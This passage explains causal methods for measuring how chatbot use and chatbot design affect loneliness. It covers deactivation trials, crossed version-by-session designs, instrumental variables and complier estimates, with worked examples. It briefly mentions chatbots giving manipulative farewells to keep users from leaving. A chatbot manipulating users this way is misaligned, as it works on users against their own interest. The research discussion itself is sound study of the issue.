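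Kirk and colleagues' "exposure" comparison comes closer to testing the effect of the amount of use. Besides the study with a month of weekday conversations, they ran a second one in which 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. At the end, the odds that people chose to say goodbye to the AI were twice as high after a month of conversations as after one session. However, Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to one study or the other, so they don't treat this difference as causal.

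*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group (p = 0.03). That group also reported more in-person contact (0.18) and more social support (0.10), but no significant change in emotional state or general well-being. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the benefit probably didn't come from giving up an AI companion. Some participants said they had started asking friends and colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI.

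This estimate is a total effect of access, because blocking the sites removed the time spent on them, their content and their convenience together. It applies to established users willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excludes the most attached users.

Dropout is a concern too. In the 14-day group, 85.9% completed the final survey of the two-week period, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group, perhaps because the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus and the other group only $5.71. If changes in loneliness had a standard deviation half as large as that of baseline loneliness, the bounds for uneven dropout run from about −0.22 to +0.03. The researchers got similar results after weighting for dropout, so the top of that range is pessimistic, but the range does include zero.

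Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16. By then everyone could use AI again, but the 14-day group reported using it less. The later result may therefore reflect a lasting benefit of the break, a continuing reduction in use, or both. ChatGPT's records, which only some people shared, showed no significant difference in use.

No chatbot trial seems to have randomised daily time limits or reminders to take a break. Experiments that change the content of a product people already use, without changing their access to it, are also more common for social media than for chatbots.

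In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to hide rude and hostile posts on Facebook, X and Reddit from some of their 664 participants for six weeks. Hiding these posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations and increased loneliness. Hiding the same share of posts at random in one control group had no effect on mental health, so the harm didn't come from having fewer posts to read.

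Earlier researchers had found that giving up Facebook for four weeks *improved* well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. The effect of removing a product therefore doesn't reveal the effect of removing only its unpleasant parts. A similar extension for chatbots could delete manipulative farewells for some people and the same number of random sentences for others. It could run on the chatbot people already use, without the company's cooperation. But even with their access unchanged, people may spend more or less time on a filtered feed or with a chatbot that lets them leave. The 0.15 is the filter's total effect, including the effect of any change in time spent.

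### Crossing the version with the amount of use

One trial could estimate both the total and the controlled direct effect by randomising which version people get and whether they choose their own time or have a fixed daily session. In the earlier example, each minute a day adds 0.05 points of loneliness, and the warmer version lowers loneliness by 0.05 points however long people talk. People who choose their own time spend 8 minutes a day with the plain version and 10 with the warmer one. The fixed session lasts 5 minutes.

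| Time per day | Plain version | Warmer version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose (8 and 10 minutes) | 2.20 | 2.25 | +0.05 |
| Fixed at 5 minutes | 2.05 | 2.00 | −0.05 |

The top row gives the total effect, +0.05, and the bottom row gives the controlled direct effect at five minutes, −0.05. Neither estimate requires a regression on minutes or any data on earlier loneliness.

The total effect is 0.10 points higher than the direct effect. In this example, that gap is the indirect effect of two extra minutes at 0.05 points each. If a minute with the warmer version did more harm than a minute with the plain one, both the direct effect and the gap would depend on session length. A trial should therefore include at least two session lengths, chosen to match the amounts of use people care about.

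A cap on use might be easier to run than a fixed session. But light users may never reach the cap, so the bottom row would give the version's effect under that cap instead of the controlled direct effect.

Being cut off may also upset people. If it makes everyone 0.04 points lonelier, both figures in the bottom row rise by that amount and the difference stays at −0.05. If it adds 0.04 points with the plain version and 0.10 with the warmer one, because people mind leaving the warmer one more, the figures become 2.09 and 2.10 and the difference becomes +0.01. That is the right estimate for someone who plans to impose five-minute sessions, but it would mislead a psychologist who wants to know how five minutes with the warmer version affects people who were happy to stop.

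The main obstacle is the number of people the trial needs. If loneliness varies within each of the four groups with a standard deviation of 0.5, after adjusting for earlier scores, the trial would need about 6,300 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.05 difference in a given row, and about 3,100 to have the same chance of detecting the 0.10 gap between the rows. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial had 2,028 people, but a company with millions of users could easily recruit enough.

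Each existing trial resembles one row. In the ChatGPT trial, people could talk for as long as they liked beyond a daily minimum, while Kirk and colleagues set the schedule in theirs. Subtracting one trial's results from the other's wouldn't give the gap, because the trials also differ in model, country and type of treatment.

### Encouragement as an instrument

Researchers can also nudge randomly chosen people to use a chatbot more or less, leaving the decision to them. If the nudge affects wellbeing only by changing use, researchers can use it as an instrumental variable to estimate the effect of a minute of use.

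Suppose reminders to take a break reduce average use from 10 minutes a day to 8, and people who get them end up 0.10 points less lonely. Dividing one difference by the other gives

$$\frac{-0.10}{-2} = 0.05 \text{ points per minute}.$$

Because a coin flip decided who got the reminders, earlier loneliness doesn't bias the ratio.

Since a chatbot's version also changes use, it may be tempting to use the version itself as the instrument in a trial that has already finished. In the linear model, the warmer version changes loneliness by $d + ab$ and use by $a$, so the ratio is

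$$\frac{d + ab}{a} = b + \frac{d}{a}.$$

This equals $b$, the effect of a minute, only if $d$ is zero, meaning that the version affects people only through minutes of use. A warmer version changes every reply, so there is little reason to expect $d$ to be zero. The table shows the results when each minute truly adds 0.05 points.

| Extra minutes ($a$) | Effect not through minutes ($d$) | Estimated effect of a minute |
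|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | +0.05 |
| 2 | −0.05 | +0.025 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

In the last row, talking appears to make people less lonely. The error grows as the version's effect on use shrinks, because the analyst divides the same $d$ by a smaller number, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it. Using the engaging voice as an instrument in the ChatGPT trial would give about −0.06 points of emotional dependence per standard deviation of use. That estimate wouldn't show that using ChatGPT more makes people less dependent on it, because a voice clearly does more than lengthen conversations.

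The largest encouragement trial of chatbots so far took place in France. Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked some people to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports a sample of more than 12,000 adults. The request substantially increased social and emotional use of AI, but it also increased loneliness and depressive feelings and lowered life satisfaction.

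This is good evidence about the effect of the request. The trial's public registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (AEA RCT Registry), lists the number of days people chatted about personal matters as a "first stage" outcome, the usual name for an instrument's effect on use. Dividing the rise in loneliness by the extra days would give the effect of a day with a personal AI conversation if the request affected loneliness only through those conversations. That is doubtful, because a daily request to discuss something personal could remind people that they have nobody else to tell.

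The result also would not apply to minutes of chatbot use in general, because the request changed what people talked about as well as how often. Topic seems to matter even when people spend the same amount of time chatting. Kirk and colleagues randomised the topic, and people assigned to discuss emotional matters for a month had slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to discuss politics (−0.06 standard deviations).

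Access is often a more believable instrument. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment at Alibaba in which randomly chosen customer-service agents got an AI assistant that the others couldn't use. Access probably changes little for an agent who never opens the assistant. The estimate applies to compliers, the agents whose use rose because they got access.

In the deactivation trial, 81% of people in the 14-day group who finished the study avoided AI throughout. Dividing the effect of −0.10 by 0.81 gives about −0.12 for those who complied. This probably overstates the effect of complying, because it treats someone who sent a single message as if they had used AI as usual.

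When people change their use by different amounts, those who respond most to a nudge count most. If a nudge changes person $i$'s use by $a_i$ minutes, and each minute changes that person's loneliness by $b_i$, the ratio estimates

$$\frac{E[a_i b_i]}{E[a_i]}.$$

Suppose half of users are casual and half are attached to the chatbot. A reminder cuts daily use by three minutes for casual users and one minute for attached users. Each minute of use adds 0.02 points of loneliness for casual users and 0.08 for attached users. The average effect of a minute is 0.05 points, but using the reminder as an instrument gives an estimate of $(3 \times 0.02 + 1 \times 0.08)/4 = 0.035$. This understates the average because the users whom each minute harms most reduce their use least.

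These differences can be large. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, analysed an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users. For two weeks, Twitter showed some people's posts more prominently, which brought them more likes and replies. The average user spent about 8 more seconds on Twitter for each extra like or reply, but the most responsive 1% spent over two minutes more. Frequent posters also gained more likes and replies than people who rarely posted. The researchers therefore used a method that lets both the number of extra likes and replies and their effect vary with people's earlier behaviour. A chatbot company could use the same method in an experiment with reminders, as long as it also surveyed enough people about their wellbeing.

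A nudge that barely changes use gives an imprecise estimate of the effect. In a trial of 1,000 people like those in the worked example, if a reminder changed use by two minutes a day, the standard error on the estimate of the 0.05 effect would be about 0.017. If it changed use by only half a minute, the standard error would be about 0.07, and the estimate could easily have the wrong sign.

Randomising reminders alongside the chatbot version would also separate the version's two effects without fixed sessions. In the example with four groups, comparing people with and without reminders gives 0.05 points per minute. The warmer version adds two minutes, or 0.10 points, and its total effect is +0.05, so the remaining effect is

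$$0.05 - 2 \times 0.05 = -0.05,$$

the same as in the row with five-minute sessions. The subtraction assumes that the minutes a reminder removes do as much harm as the minutes that warmth adds. This could fail if people respond to reminders by skipping idle chat but respond to warmth by staying up late to talk about their problems.
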